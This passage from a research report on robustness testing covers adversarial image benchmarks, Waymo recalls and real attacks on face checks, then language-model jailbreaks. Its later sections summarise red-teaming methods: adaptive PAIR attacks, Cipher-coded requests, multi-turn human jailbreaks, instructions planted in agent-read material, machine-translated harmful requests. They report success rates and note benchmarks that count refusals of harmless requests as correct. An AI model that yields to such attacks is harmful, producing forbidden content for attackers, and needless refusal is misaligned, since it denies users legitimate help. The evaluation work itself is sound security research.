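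The revised results neither confirm nor contradict the fall under heavier L-infinity training, because the models in the table stop at 8/255 and the fall in the first version began beyond that point. Accuracy on the eight attacks rose from 6.4% at a training strength of 2/255 to 7.9% at 4/255 and 10.0% at 8/255.

Testing with the worst settings instead of random ones can also move a model from first place to last. With random settings for the same eight kinds of change, an undefended ResNet-50 scored 55.2%, ahead of the L2-trained model (43.2%) and the L-infinity-trained one (40.6%). With optimised settings, the undefended model fell to 1.6% and came last. A buyer would therefore choose the undefended model if the concern were accidental damage to images, but one of the other two if it were an attacker.

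A weak search can produce a false reordering. Kaufmann and colleagues' best model on the eight attacks was a large version of DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled pictures without adversarial training. They compared it with a hardened ResNet-50 on L-infinity noise, using 100 ImageNet classes. Under PGD, the hardened model led by 45.7% to 39.7% at a noise limit of four levels, but DINOv2 led by 37.7% to 15.7% at eight, so the order seemed to depend on the limit. Under stronger attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2 fell to 0.0% at both limits, while the hardened model kept 44.6% and 13.6%.

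The eight attacks in the benchmark also use PGD, but to search their settings instead of the pixels. DINOv2's leading score of 27.7% may therefore be too high as well. Unreadable images are a less likely source of error, since people labelled 91.2% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 95.4% of the unaltered ones. For Glitch, however, they labelled only 80.2% correctly.

### Hundreds of models that mostly keep their order

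The strongest evidence for stable rankings comes from *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which ran about 60,700 evaluations on 706 models, nearly all of them trained to resist norm-bounded noise. Some evaluations applied the attack used in training to different images, such as newly collected photographs or images with artificial fog. Others kept the original images but changed the attack.

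For CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity noise, the rank correlations with robustness on the ordinary test were:

| What changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Newly collected or differently styled pictures | 1.00 |
| Artificial corruptions of the pictures | 0.99 |
| A larger budget or a different norm | 0.98 |
| Attacks outside the norm balls | 0.85 |

Scores can change even when the rank correlation is near-perfect. On newly collected and differently styled pictures, robustness followed the line 0.64 × ordinary robustness − 6.3. A model with 70% accuracy under attack on the ordinary test would have about 38.5% on these pictures, and one with 50% would have about 25.7%.

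These results are compatible with the reversals in ImageNet-UA because the first two rows of the table use the same norm ball around new pictures, while ImageNet-UA changes what the attacker can do to a picture. The last row corresponds to that change, and it shows the weakest agreement.

The 0.85 correlation is for the average of four attacks, and it overstates the agreement for some of them. Li and colleagues used a straight line to predict models' results on each attack from their ordinary robustness. The line explained 83% of the variation for an attack that changes colours, but only 10% for one that warps the image, and 29% and 2% for two that limit changes using a learned measure of visual similarity. Averaging may have cancelled out some of the models' individual strengths and weaknesses. A developer expecting warped images would learn little from the correlation with the average.

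The correlation also depends on the range of models compared. Li and colleagues argue that their mix of designs and training methods makes the trend more significant, and the mix does make it less likely that the trend is a quirk of one method. But a wide range of quality also makes a high correlation easier to obtain, and the CIFAR-10 models they list as hardened against L-infinity noise range from 43.3% to 70.8% on the ordinary test. When they left out the poorer models, the correlation became weaker still for the kinds of picture where it was already weak. The 13 models in ImageNet-UA followed a similar pattern, with perfect agreement among the weak models and disagreement among the strong ones, which buyers usually choose from.

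Individual models can also move far even when the overall ranking is stable. One CIFAR-10 model, by Rahul Rade and Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, fell from 22nd place to 57th when the test included changed pictures and unfamiliar attacks. Its robustness dropped by 46 points on pictures with Gaussian noise, compared with an average drop of 9. Another, by Tianyu Pang and colleagues, rose from 70th to third. Its accuracy was only 32.5% on changed pictures but 46.2% under unfamiliar attacks, and the combined score weights the two equally.

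That choice of weights affects which model ranks first. The model that came first on the ordinary test scored 44.5% on changed pictures and 35.8% under unfamiliar attacks. With equal weights, it stays just ahead of Pang and colleagues' model, but the order reverses if unfamiliar attacks get more than about 54% of the weight. The unfamiliar attacks are also worth rerunning with a stronger search, since an unusually good result on one group of attacks can have the same cause as DINOv2's.

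The choice of test images can also make a ranking uninformative. According to *LAION-C* (2025), most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C no longer count as a distribution shift for models trained on huge collections of web images, which already contain blur and compression damage. As recent models' scores approach the maximum, small differences decide their order.

### A robot policy that ignores noise but not the camera

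Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) provide an extreme recent case in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their policy, w²VLA, takes separate inputs for where an object is and what to do with it. They compared it with π0.5 and two versions of OTTER, a smaller policy, on LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues' set of varied tabletop tasks. The table includes the better version of OTTER.

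| Condition | π0.5 | OTTER | w²VLA | Fall for w²VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.9% | 77.2% | 88.6% | |
| Sensor noise | 86.7% | 60.4% | 88.1% | 0.5 |
| Reworded instructions | 86.5% | 20.6% | 88.6% | 0.0 |
| Background | 95.2% | 68.6% | 87.5% | 1.1 |
| Lighting | 96.1% | 70.8% | 87.0% | 1.6 |
| Object layout | 86.0% | 52.3% | 67.3% | 21.3 |
| Starting position | 76.6% | 47.6% | 59.9% | 28.7 |
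| Camera position | 72.0% | 49.1% | 9.8% | 78.8 |
| Overall | 84.6% | 51.4% | 69.7% | 18.8 |

Of the four policies, w²VLA comes first on sensor noise, second overall and last when the camera moves. It fails when the camera moves because it receives the object's location as a position in the image and learns which arm movement goes with each position. After the move, the same image position corresponds to a different place on the table, so the arm goes to the wrong spot. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest giving the policy locations in three dimensions relative to the robot instead.

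Some of w²VLA's strengths also come from the set-up. The simulator supplied the objects' positions, because several LIBERO objects don't look like what their names describe. A separate planner is meant to turn reworded instructions back into standard commands before they reach the policy, which explains why rewording did no harm. Its first-place rankings on noise and wording are therefore weak evidence of how the policy would do without this help.

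Ranking models by how much their success rate falls, instead of by the success rate itself, changes the order again. When the background changes, w²VLA's success rate falls less than π0.5's, but π0.5 still succeeds more often. Effective robustness addresses a similar problem for classifiers.

The overall score for w²VLA is the mean of its scores on the seven kinds of change, so camera moves count for one seventh. If camera moves made up more than about 40% of the changes a robot meets, and the other six kinds were equally common, OTTER would succeed more often than w²VLA. A factory with bolted cameras and a household where people often bump into the robot could reasonably choose different policies from the same results.

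### The cost of training on several kinds of change

When a model is more robust to some kinds of change than others, an obvious response is to train it on every kind at once. Kang and colleagues tried this with pairs of attacks. At each step, they attacked every training image in both ways and trained on whichever version gave the larger loss. The table compares the resulting models with models trained only on the second attack of each pair, at the same strength.

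| Pair | L-infinity score: second attack only | L-infinity score: both | Second attack's score: that attack only | Second attack's score: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity and L2 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 88.5 | 87.3 |
| L-infinity and L1 | 59 | 44 | 87 | 62 |
| L-infinity and Elastic | 31 | 69 | 91 | 43 |

Models trained only on L-infinity noise at the strengths used in these pairs scored 82.6 (for the first two rows) and 89.1 (for the third) on that noise. Every jointly trained model therefore scored lower on each attack than the model trained on that attack alone. The drop was small for L2 and large for the other two.

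Part of the reason is that the specialist only has to minimise the loss on one attack. A jointly trained model can match it only if the same weights are best for both attacks, and sometimes no such weights exist. Suppose every bus is long and yellow, and every van is short and white. One attack changes a vehicle's apparent colour and the other its apparent length. A model can withstand either attack alone by using only the feature that the attack leaves unchanged. But if either attack may occur, a long white vehicle could be a recoloured bus or a lengthened van, and the two can't be told apart from the picture. With equal numbers of buses and vans, any model's accuracies under the two attacks add to 100%, so no model can exceed 50% on both. The specialists and the jointly trained model could all still classify every unaltered picture correctly.

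The L1 results need another explanation, because the model trained only on L1 noise beat the jointly trained one on both attacks. A network of the same design could therefore do better on both. Joint training evidently failed to find good weights, perhaps because the harder problem needed more computation or a different training schedule. Joint training against L-infinity and L2 noise already took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the score on unforeseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9.

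Better training methods reduce the tradeoff. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained with a learned noise generator to cover several norms. It averaged 51.1% accuracy on their attacks, compared with 39.8% for a model trained on L-infinity noise, and its ordinary accuracy was also higher (88.9% against 86.5%). Combining L-infinity training with PixMix, a form of data augmentation, raised the average from 37.3% to 45.1%. These averages don't show whether either model matched specialist models on the attacks the specialists were trained against.

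### What to publish instead of one number

A benchmark should publish accuracy for each kind of change at several sizes, next to accuracy on unaltered inputs. Readers can then see where the models change rank and apply weights that fit their own deployment. If the benchmark also reports an average, it should state the weights and show whether the ranking holds under reasonable changes to them, such as leaving out one attack. In the revised ImageNet-UA, that check would have shown that the L2 model's lead depended on the JPEG attack.

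The same table should list the search method and its number of steps. The benchmark should retest leading models with a stronger search, because a failure the search misses raises a model's rank as much as real robustness does.

It should also release the result for every image, because accuracies for separate attacks don't determine a model's accuracy against an attacker who can choose between them. If a model keeps 60% accuracy under one attack and 70% under another, the share of images that survive both could be anything from 30% to 60%. The mean, 65%, is the model's expected accuracy against an attacker who has to use one of the two at random. For the two hardened ResNet-50s in the revised ImageNet-UA, the means are 10.0% and 13.9%, but an attacker free to choose could always use Kaleidoscope, which reduces their accuracies to 0.7% and 0.3%.

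## What has failed in deployment

Weighting a benchmark's results to fit a deployment requires knowing what goes wrong in that deployment. The public record of failures in Waymo's driverless taxis is unusually detailed because manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

### What a record leaves out

An incident record contains only the failures that somebody noticed and reported:

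recorded failures = actual failures × chance that someone notices × chance that they report it

Suppose accidents and attacks each cause 100 failures in a year. People notice and report 80% of the accidental failures, because a car among traffic cones is easy to see, but only 5% of the attacks, because attackers hide what they do. The record would contain 16 times as many accidents as attacks, 80 compared with 5, even though both were equally common.

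Accident records are incomplete too. When NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in October 2025, its file held one incident, from a media report, and none reported by the manufacturer. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta another six. Waymo's defect filing lists 12 citations. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the regulator has marked its total count as confidential. Violations aren't the same as citations, and none of these counts comes with the number of stopped buses the cars encountered, so none gives a failure rate.

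The recall form has a field for the cause of a defect, but it is blank in the filings on school buses, flooded roads and the first set of freeway closures. The filings also don't describe how Waymo had tested its cars. Waymo's world model can generate floods and rearranged roads, so a car that failed on the road may have passed a slightly different version of the scene in simulation.

### Closed freeway lanes

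NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo cars and describes two groups of failures. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo updated the software in June, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. It then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

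| Period in 2026 | Entries listed | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Made another update to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway rides nationwide, after California had banned them |

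Wilkins (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the November update came only three days before the last three entries. Each change may have fixed one way that cars enter closed lanes and left others open, or it may have made entries rarer without ending them. The counts, 13 entries in 38 days in spring and 11 in 40 days in autumn, can't show which happened, because the cars may have driven many more freeway miles in one period than in the other.

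The June filing describes the defect as wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Tests would have to search different spaces to find these two faults. If a car failed to recognise a closure sign, a test on photographs of such signs in varied light and at varied angles might have caught it. But if a car recognised the cones and drove between them to avoid something else, changing how the cones look would not reproduce the failure. The gap between two cones is often wide enough for a car, and drivers treat it as closed only because of what the whole row means.

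A simulated scenario can contain that second fault if it combines a closure with a competing hazard, but the search also needs a safety requirement that the fault would violate, such as "always stay out of closed lanes". Waymo reported no collisions in the autumn entries, so a falsification search that scored only distance to other vehicles and people could have rated every one of them safe.

Fifteen of the 24 entries happened on just three days. It is unclear from the filing whether the cars met the same closures. But cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, so a single misleading scene can affect much of a fleet before anyone intervenes.

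### A school bus that the car had recognised

The school bus that has served as an example of image classification turns up in a recall where classification was not the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the failure, which affected 3,067 cars:

1. The car slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm.
2. While it waited, the software judged that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
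3. A feature meant to keep the car from blocking such vehicles then moved it forward, past the bus.

That feature already existed, but it caused this behaviour only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Each part could therefore have passed its own tests, with the failure appearing only when the two ran together. A search over the bus's pose would have missed the failure, and so would a simulation that ended once the car had stopped correctly. Rerunning complete encounters with stopped buses after every release could have found it.

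Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date. A query isn't a finding that the fix failed, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

At least one later incident happened differently. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a message asking a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Five other drivers at the scene broke the same rule by passing the bus.

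Testing the car's software alone would miss this failure. The tester would have to include wrong answers from the remote worker among the test conditions and check whether the car acts on them when its own cameras still show flashing lights. The public record doesn't show how many of the later incidents involved a remote worker.

### Floodwater, a hidden officer and a roadblock

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another case in which the sensors worked. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The system would have passed a test that checked only whether it detects water. The recall covered 3,791 cars.

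One of the November recalls concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed an officer's directions but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. This is hard to express as an image test at all, because the correct action depends on earlier images:

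correct action now = h(image 1, image 2, ..., latest image)

A van could hide a traffic officer who has just signalled "stop" in one drive and "go" in another, leaving the latest images identical. If both drives are equally common, a system that uses only the latest image can't be right more than half the time, however robust it is to noise, fog or rotation. The tester has to vary when the officer disappears and for how long.

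Timing also mattered when a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. The car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls meeting such a roadblock, not knowing what it was, and staying behind the police. In a single frame, the scene could look like a slow vehicle with free space beside it, but a driver who sees both the weaving and the flashing lights can tell that nobody should overtake.

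Waymo first responded to the flood by keeping its cars away from roads and weather where they might encounter another one, and it is now responding to closed freeway lanes by keeping its cars off freeways. Both measures lower frequency-weighted risk by reducing how often a car encounters the situation, but they don't change its chance of failing there. This protects people quickly, but a later fall in incidents doesn't show whether the software has improved.

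### Crashes and near misses

Waymo's robotaxis had these failures, but the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, and 95% fewer serious crashes (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

An average over so many miles can hide a serious weakness in a rare place. Suppose the cars have 18% of the human crash rate on ordinary roads but ten times the human rate in construction zones, which make up 0.1% of their miles. If people crash equally often in both places, the cars' overall rate is 0.999 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 10, or about 0.19 of the human rate, and the company could still report 81% fewer crashes. Nothing in the record shows that Waymo's cars are this bad in construction zones, but the example explains how California's regulator could reasonably call freeway operations an "imminent hazard"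 to workers despite the good average.

### What attackers have done

None of the recalls involved an attacker. People also evade deployed models deliberately, but the best-known cases don't look much like optimised noise. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly use simple tactics. In one of their case studies, phishing pages evaded a commercial detector that compares a page's appearance with that of known brands. The tactics included blurring and cropping the imitated company's logo. The attackers needed no access to the model, and a search over blur and cropping would include these failures.

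Two older face-recognition cases in *ATLAS*, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE, depended even less on a weakness in the model. In China, two people defeated the face check on a local government tax system. They bought photographs, animated them so that the faces seemed to blink, and made a phone submit the video in place of its camera's view. The fraud was worth about $77 million. In California, a man claimed unemployment benefits under stolen names in 2020 and 2021. He put photographs of himself in wigs on fake driving licences, then wore the same wigs in the selfies that the system compared with the licence photographs.

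In the California case, the face matcher correctly matched the selfie to the licence photo, since both showed the same person. A search for images that cause matching errors, in a norm ball or anywhere else, would have missed the fraud. The operator needed to test whether the whole identity check accepts a forged document.

| Incident | What varied | Who or what caused it | A test that could have found it |
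|---|---|---|---|
| Closed ramps and lanes | Signs, cones and nearby hazards | Ordinary roadworks | Simulated closures, with a rule against entering them |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The predicted intentions of other vehicles | A software release | Full bus encounters, rerun after each release |
| School bus, January 2026 | A remote worker's answer | A human mistake | Simulation that includes wrong answers |
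| Flooded road | Water on a fast road | Weather | Simulated floods, with a rule about stopping |
| Hidden police officer | What the car could see, over time | Something blocking the view | Simulation that hides the officer after a signal |
| Phishing pages | Blurred or cropped logos | Attackers | Search over simple image edits |
| Tax system | The source of the video | Attackers | Security test of the phone and its camera |
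| Benefit claims | Wigs and forged licences | An attacker | Staged fraud against the whole identity check |

These cases are still a biased sample of attacks. An analyst can see a blurred logo on a phishing page, but not faint noise. Many companies may also not have looked for attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The record is therefore good evidence that simple tactics work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses optimised ones.

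### When a rare attack is worth testing for

Even if optimised attacks are rare, defenders of worst-case testing can reply that frequency is a poor guide to risk when one success does great harm or attackers gain by waiting. Ballot counting meets both conditions. Someone with a working attack on a ballot classifier has good reason to save it for a close and important race, since using it earlier risks exposing it.

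A record without attacks is weak evidence of safety in such a case. If ten elections pass without an attack, the chance of an attack in any one election could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Even that limit assumes that the chance is the same every time and that officials would have noticed an attack, and neither assumption holds if the attacker waits and hides.

The reply is less convincing for road signs, which a vandal can simply knock over. The size of robotaxi fleets makes it somewhat stronger, since a pattern that fools one car will probably fool others with the same software. The attacker would still need a pattern that works without access to the model, and few of the sign attacks tested on commercial cars worked without it.

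High stakes also don't determine which search space to test first, because attackers care about the cost of each success. If cropping an image costs $10 and works 30% of the time, each success costs about $33. An optimised pattern that costs $100 and works 60% of the time costs about $167 per success, so a sensible attacker would crop the image. If the defender then cuts cropping's success rate to 3%, each success costs about $333 and the optimised pattern becomes the better choice. Developers should therefore test cheap tactics first, but they can't assume attackers will keep using them once defences improve. Optimised attacks are also getting cheaper, as the licence-plate border showed.

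## Search spaces for text

A photograph can be changed too faintly for anyone to see, but any change to the wording of a sentence is visible. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and no token lies a thousandth of the way from "bus" to "van". Testers can count edits instead, but the count is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. "Passengers may now board" and "Passengers may not board" differ by one letter, while a complete rewording can mean the same as the original. An edit limit that preserved the meaning of every sentence would have to exclude even single-letter changes.

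An advantage of discrete text is that a tester can search a small space completely. If each word in a 20-word sentence has ten synonyms, there are 200 ways to swap one word and 19,000 ways to swap two. If any number of words can be swapped, there are about 7 × 10^20 versions, so the tester has to search selectively again.

| Search space | Would a user write it? | Does the intended answer stay the same? |
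|---|---|---|
| Character edits | Yes, as typing errors | Usually, if readers can still recover the word |
| Synonym swaps | Yes, if the result is fluent | Often not, because few synonyms are exact |
| Paraphrases | Yes, all the time | Only if the paraphrase is accurate |
| Optimised token strings | Not by accident, but an attacker could paste one in | Usually, because the original request is still there |
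| Whole conversations | Yes | It depends on everything said earlier |
| Internal activations | No, nobody can type one | Unclear, because there is no text to read |

### Synonym attacks under stricter rules

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two attacks that swap words for synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. One attack, TextFooler, changed "riveting" to "baffling" in a film review, and the classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, which was arguably correct for the new text. People rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how well the attacks preserved meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other attack 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that the team considered acceptable.

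The team then tightened TextFooler's rules. Software represents each word as a list of numbers and scores how similar two words are, up to 1. TextFooler had accepted swaps that scored at least 0.5, and the new version required at least 0.9. It also required the whole sentences to score at least 0.98 for similarity and rejected any swap that introduced a grammatical error. The table shows how often each version fooled BERT, a language model from 2018.

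| Dataset | Original rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same task, more varied text) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the drop came from the word-similarity rule. Removing it raised success on Yelp back to 74.6%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 5.8%.

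A threshold strict enough to remove most bad swaps will also remove some good ones, so the drop of 71 to 88 points doesn't mean that this share of the original attacks was invalid. The stricter rates may understate how often a valid swap could fool BERT. They may also include some invalid swaps, because the usual automatic checks on meaning and grammar are unreliable. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found them highly insufficient. Even a perfect check on meaning wouldn't keep every label correct. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer.

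Loose rules also made TextFooler look stronger than the other attack, which uses a genetic algorithm. TextFooler's published success rate was higher because it was searching a larger space. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same rules, the genetic algorithm did slightly better, by 95.0% to 91.1% under loose rules and 12.0% to 10.6% under strict ones, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

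Some newer benchmarks check the labels after editing the texts. *DecisionRobust* (2026) built 3,932 altered, label-checked texts by attacking one model, then tested that model and five others on them. The attack that worked best on the first model also worked best on the others, but by a much smaller margin. Two other attacks were more successful on a different model than on the one they were built against.

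### Tests of named abilities

Behavioural test suites are the closest text counterpart to turning a bus or adding fog. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which organises tests by linguistic ability, such as handling negation. The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes CheckList's three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples of one ability. An invariance test makes a label-preserving change, such as replacing one city's name with another's in a complaint about an airline, and checks that the model's answer stays the same. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, such as adding "and the crew were rude".

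Directional tests can reveal when a model has become robust by ignoring something that matters, like the robot that learned to disregard colour. An attack that searches only for unwanted changes in the answer would miss this failure.

In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. A team also found new bugs in its commercial sentiment model, which it had already tested extensively. But the method depends on what testers think of, and a failed test doesn't show how often users write sentences like the one tested.

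### No agreed boundary for chat models

Testers of chat models usually look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that this problem is much less well defined than pixel noise. An image tester has to limit how much the image changes, because if a cat is replaced with a dog, the answer "dog" is correct. A forbidden answer is wrong whatever the input was, so researchers almost always allow any text, which leaves them no shared, limited search space in which to compare defences.

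Success is also hard to define, because "harmful" has no formal meaning and testers usually let another language model decide. Under a careless definition, an attack succeeds even if the model only repeats harmful text that the user supplied. *GPT-Red*, a 2026 OpenAI paper on an automated attacker, addresses this with validity rules. The rules reject attempts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for it in another form, as well as attempts that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

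The requests need checking too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked at a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. They judged that, of the ten about political activities, one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A test that requires the model to refuse a harmless request will mark a correct answer as a failure.

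Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that the field has moved from a toy problem to the real one. On this view, researchers could have limited jailbreaks to a few edits per sentence, but they chose to study attackers as they are. Rando and colleagues reply that demonstrating real harm and making scientific progress need different standards. Showing that a deployed model can do serious harm is useful even without a precise definition of harm, but scientific progress requires a problem defined precisely enough to measure.

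*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes measuring how rare a prompt's short word sequences are in ordinary text and allowing only prompts below a set limit. The most effective attacks used much rarer sequences than real text does, and the limit lowered success rates even for attacks built to stay within it. The measure doesn't depend on the model under test, so testers can use it to compare attacks across models. But it doesn't restrict meaning, so a fluent harmful request passes easily. A limit strict enough to exclude optimised strings might also exclude a real user's computer code or bad spelling.

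### People and machines as attackers

Optimised strings and human conversations can give very different estimates of how robust the same defence is. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences on 240 harmful requests. For each request, up to three experienced testers had 30 minutes each to talk the model into answering. The automated success rate counts every request for which at least one of six automated attacks worked.

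| Defence | Automated attacks succeeded | People succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CYGNET | 0% | 70.4% |
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |

CYGNET ranks first against automated attacks and second against people, and RR the reverse. The rank correlation is 0.8, so the two tests give similar rankings, but they give vastly different estimates of risk. The change in first place is less certain than it looks, because CYGNET's 0% comes from its developers' own tests, which used a different set-up.

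The columns differ in more than whether people or software ran the attacks. The automated attacks sent a single message, while the people could hold a conversation, and about 92% of the people's successes took more than one turn. Much of their advantage may therefore have come from the larger search space. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that human testers are superior.

More recent comparisons favour automation. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security puzzles hosted by their company, Dreadnode. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, and those who worked by hand solved 47.6%. When manual users succeeded, they were often faster on puzzles that required creative reasoning.

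This difference probably overstates the benefit of automation. The analysis treated sessions of ten messages or fewer as manual and sessions of more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who gave up early counted as a manual failure. Users who can write an attack program may also be more skilled to begin with.

OpenAI's GPT-Red is a language model trained to attack other models, which learn to resist it at the same time. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a test with instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Part of this difference comes from being able to try attacks on the target first. The *GPT-Red* paper reports that an ordinary model, GPT-5.5, did about as well as people without that access and much better with it. Rando and colleagues' claim that the best attacks often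 come from human experts is therefore out of date for at least this kind of test.

GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted all the stored human attacks, but GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts. The human attacks were written earlier and weren't adapted to the new model, so people might still find new ones that work. An attacker whose methods the model hadn't trained against might also do better than GPT-Red.

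People can also look outside the space that a program searches. The *GPT-Red* paper says that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that its system never tried. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) observes that people often miss unnatural but effective inputs, while automated methods have failed to find some human strategies that work on many models.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that automation searches a given list of harms more thoroughly but can't reveal what is missing from the list. He machine-translated 75 harmful requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog and tested them on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages. But software labelled the answers, and it may make more mistakes outside English. The result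 also doesn't show that only people can find such failures, since a program can easily search over languages once someone adds them to its settings.

### Prompts from real users

Prompts collected from real conversations are the text equivalent of unaltered photographs. They need no argument for their plausibility because people actually wrote them. Alongside synthetic datasets, *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) uses two such collections: ToxicChat, from conversations between users and AI systems, and WildJailbreak, which the paper describes as mined from production conversations. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) advises developers to include any real interactions they have with their own application.

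A collection of jailbreak attempts can't show how often failures occur, just as a set of photographs chosen because models got them wrong can't. It also goes out of date as users respond to new defences. NIST supports competitions among human attackers partly because real adversaries keep adapting to their targets. But competition entrants aren't a random sample of attackers either. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that many are beginners or submit the same thing repeatedly, which lowers the average success rate. Each attempt also takes a person far more work than it takes a program, so equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal effort.

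### Whether the ranking of models changes

Neither Mulla and colleagues nor OpenAI ranked several models under both human and automated attack, so the table of four defences is still the most direct evidence on how rankings compare between the two. There is better evidence that a model's rank depends on the kind of automated attack. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models from 0 to 100 on resistance to several attacks, including PAIR, which uses a language model to revise each attempt based on the target's answer, and Cipher, which disguises the request in code.

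| Model | PAIR | Cipher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.00 | 96.80 |
| Claude-3.5 | 41.00 | 71.55 |
| Grok 4 | 23.00 | 99.72 |

Grok 4 is the most robust of the three models against coded requests and the least robust against an attacker that adapts. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models and also found extremely uneven success across attacks, even for newer models.

Changing the attack doesn't always change the order of the models, but it can change the gaps between them. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three models with a one-message persuasion attack and a longer automated search. Combined, the two attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. Persuasion alone gave the same order, with rates of 0.42%, 3.00% and 7.63%. But the rate for Fable 5.1 was about 18 times the rate for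 Fable 5 with persuasion alone, compared with about three times for both attacks combined.

A tester has to rule out differences in how successes are counted before attributing a change in the attacks' ranking to the search space. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for a new attack, which had 392 tries at each request, and 31% for an older one, which had a single try. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a chance of 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Without using any attack, the same researchers sampled 50 answers from Llama 2, an older model, to each unaltered request and got at least one "success" for 83% of requests.

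The judge can also create a false difference between models. If a share α of attempts really succeed, the judge recognises a share c of those successes and wrongly counts a share w of the failures, then:

reported rate = c × α + w × (1 − α)

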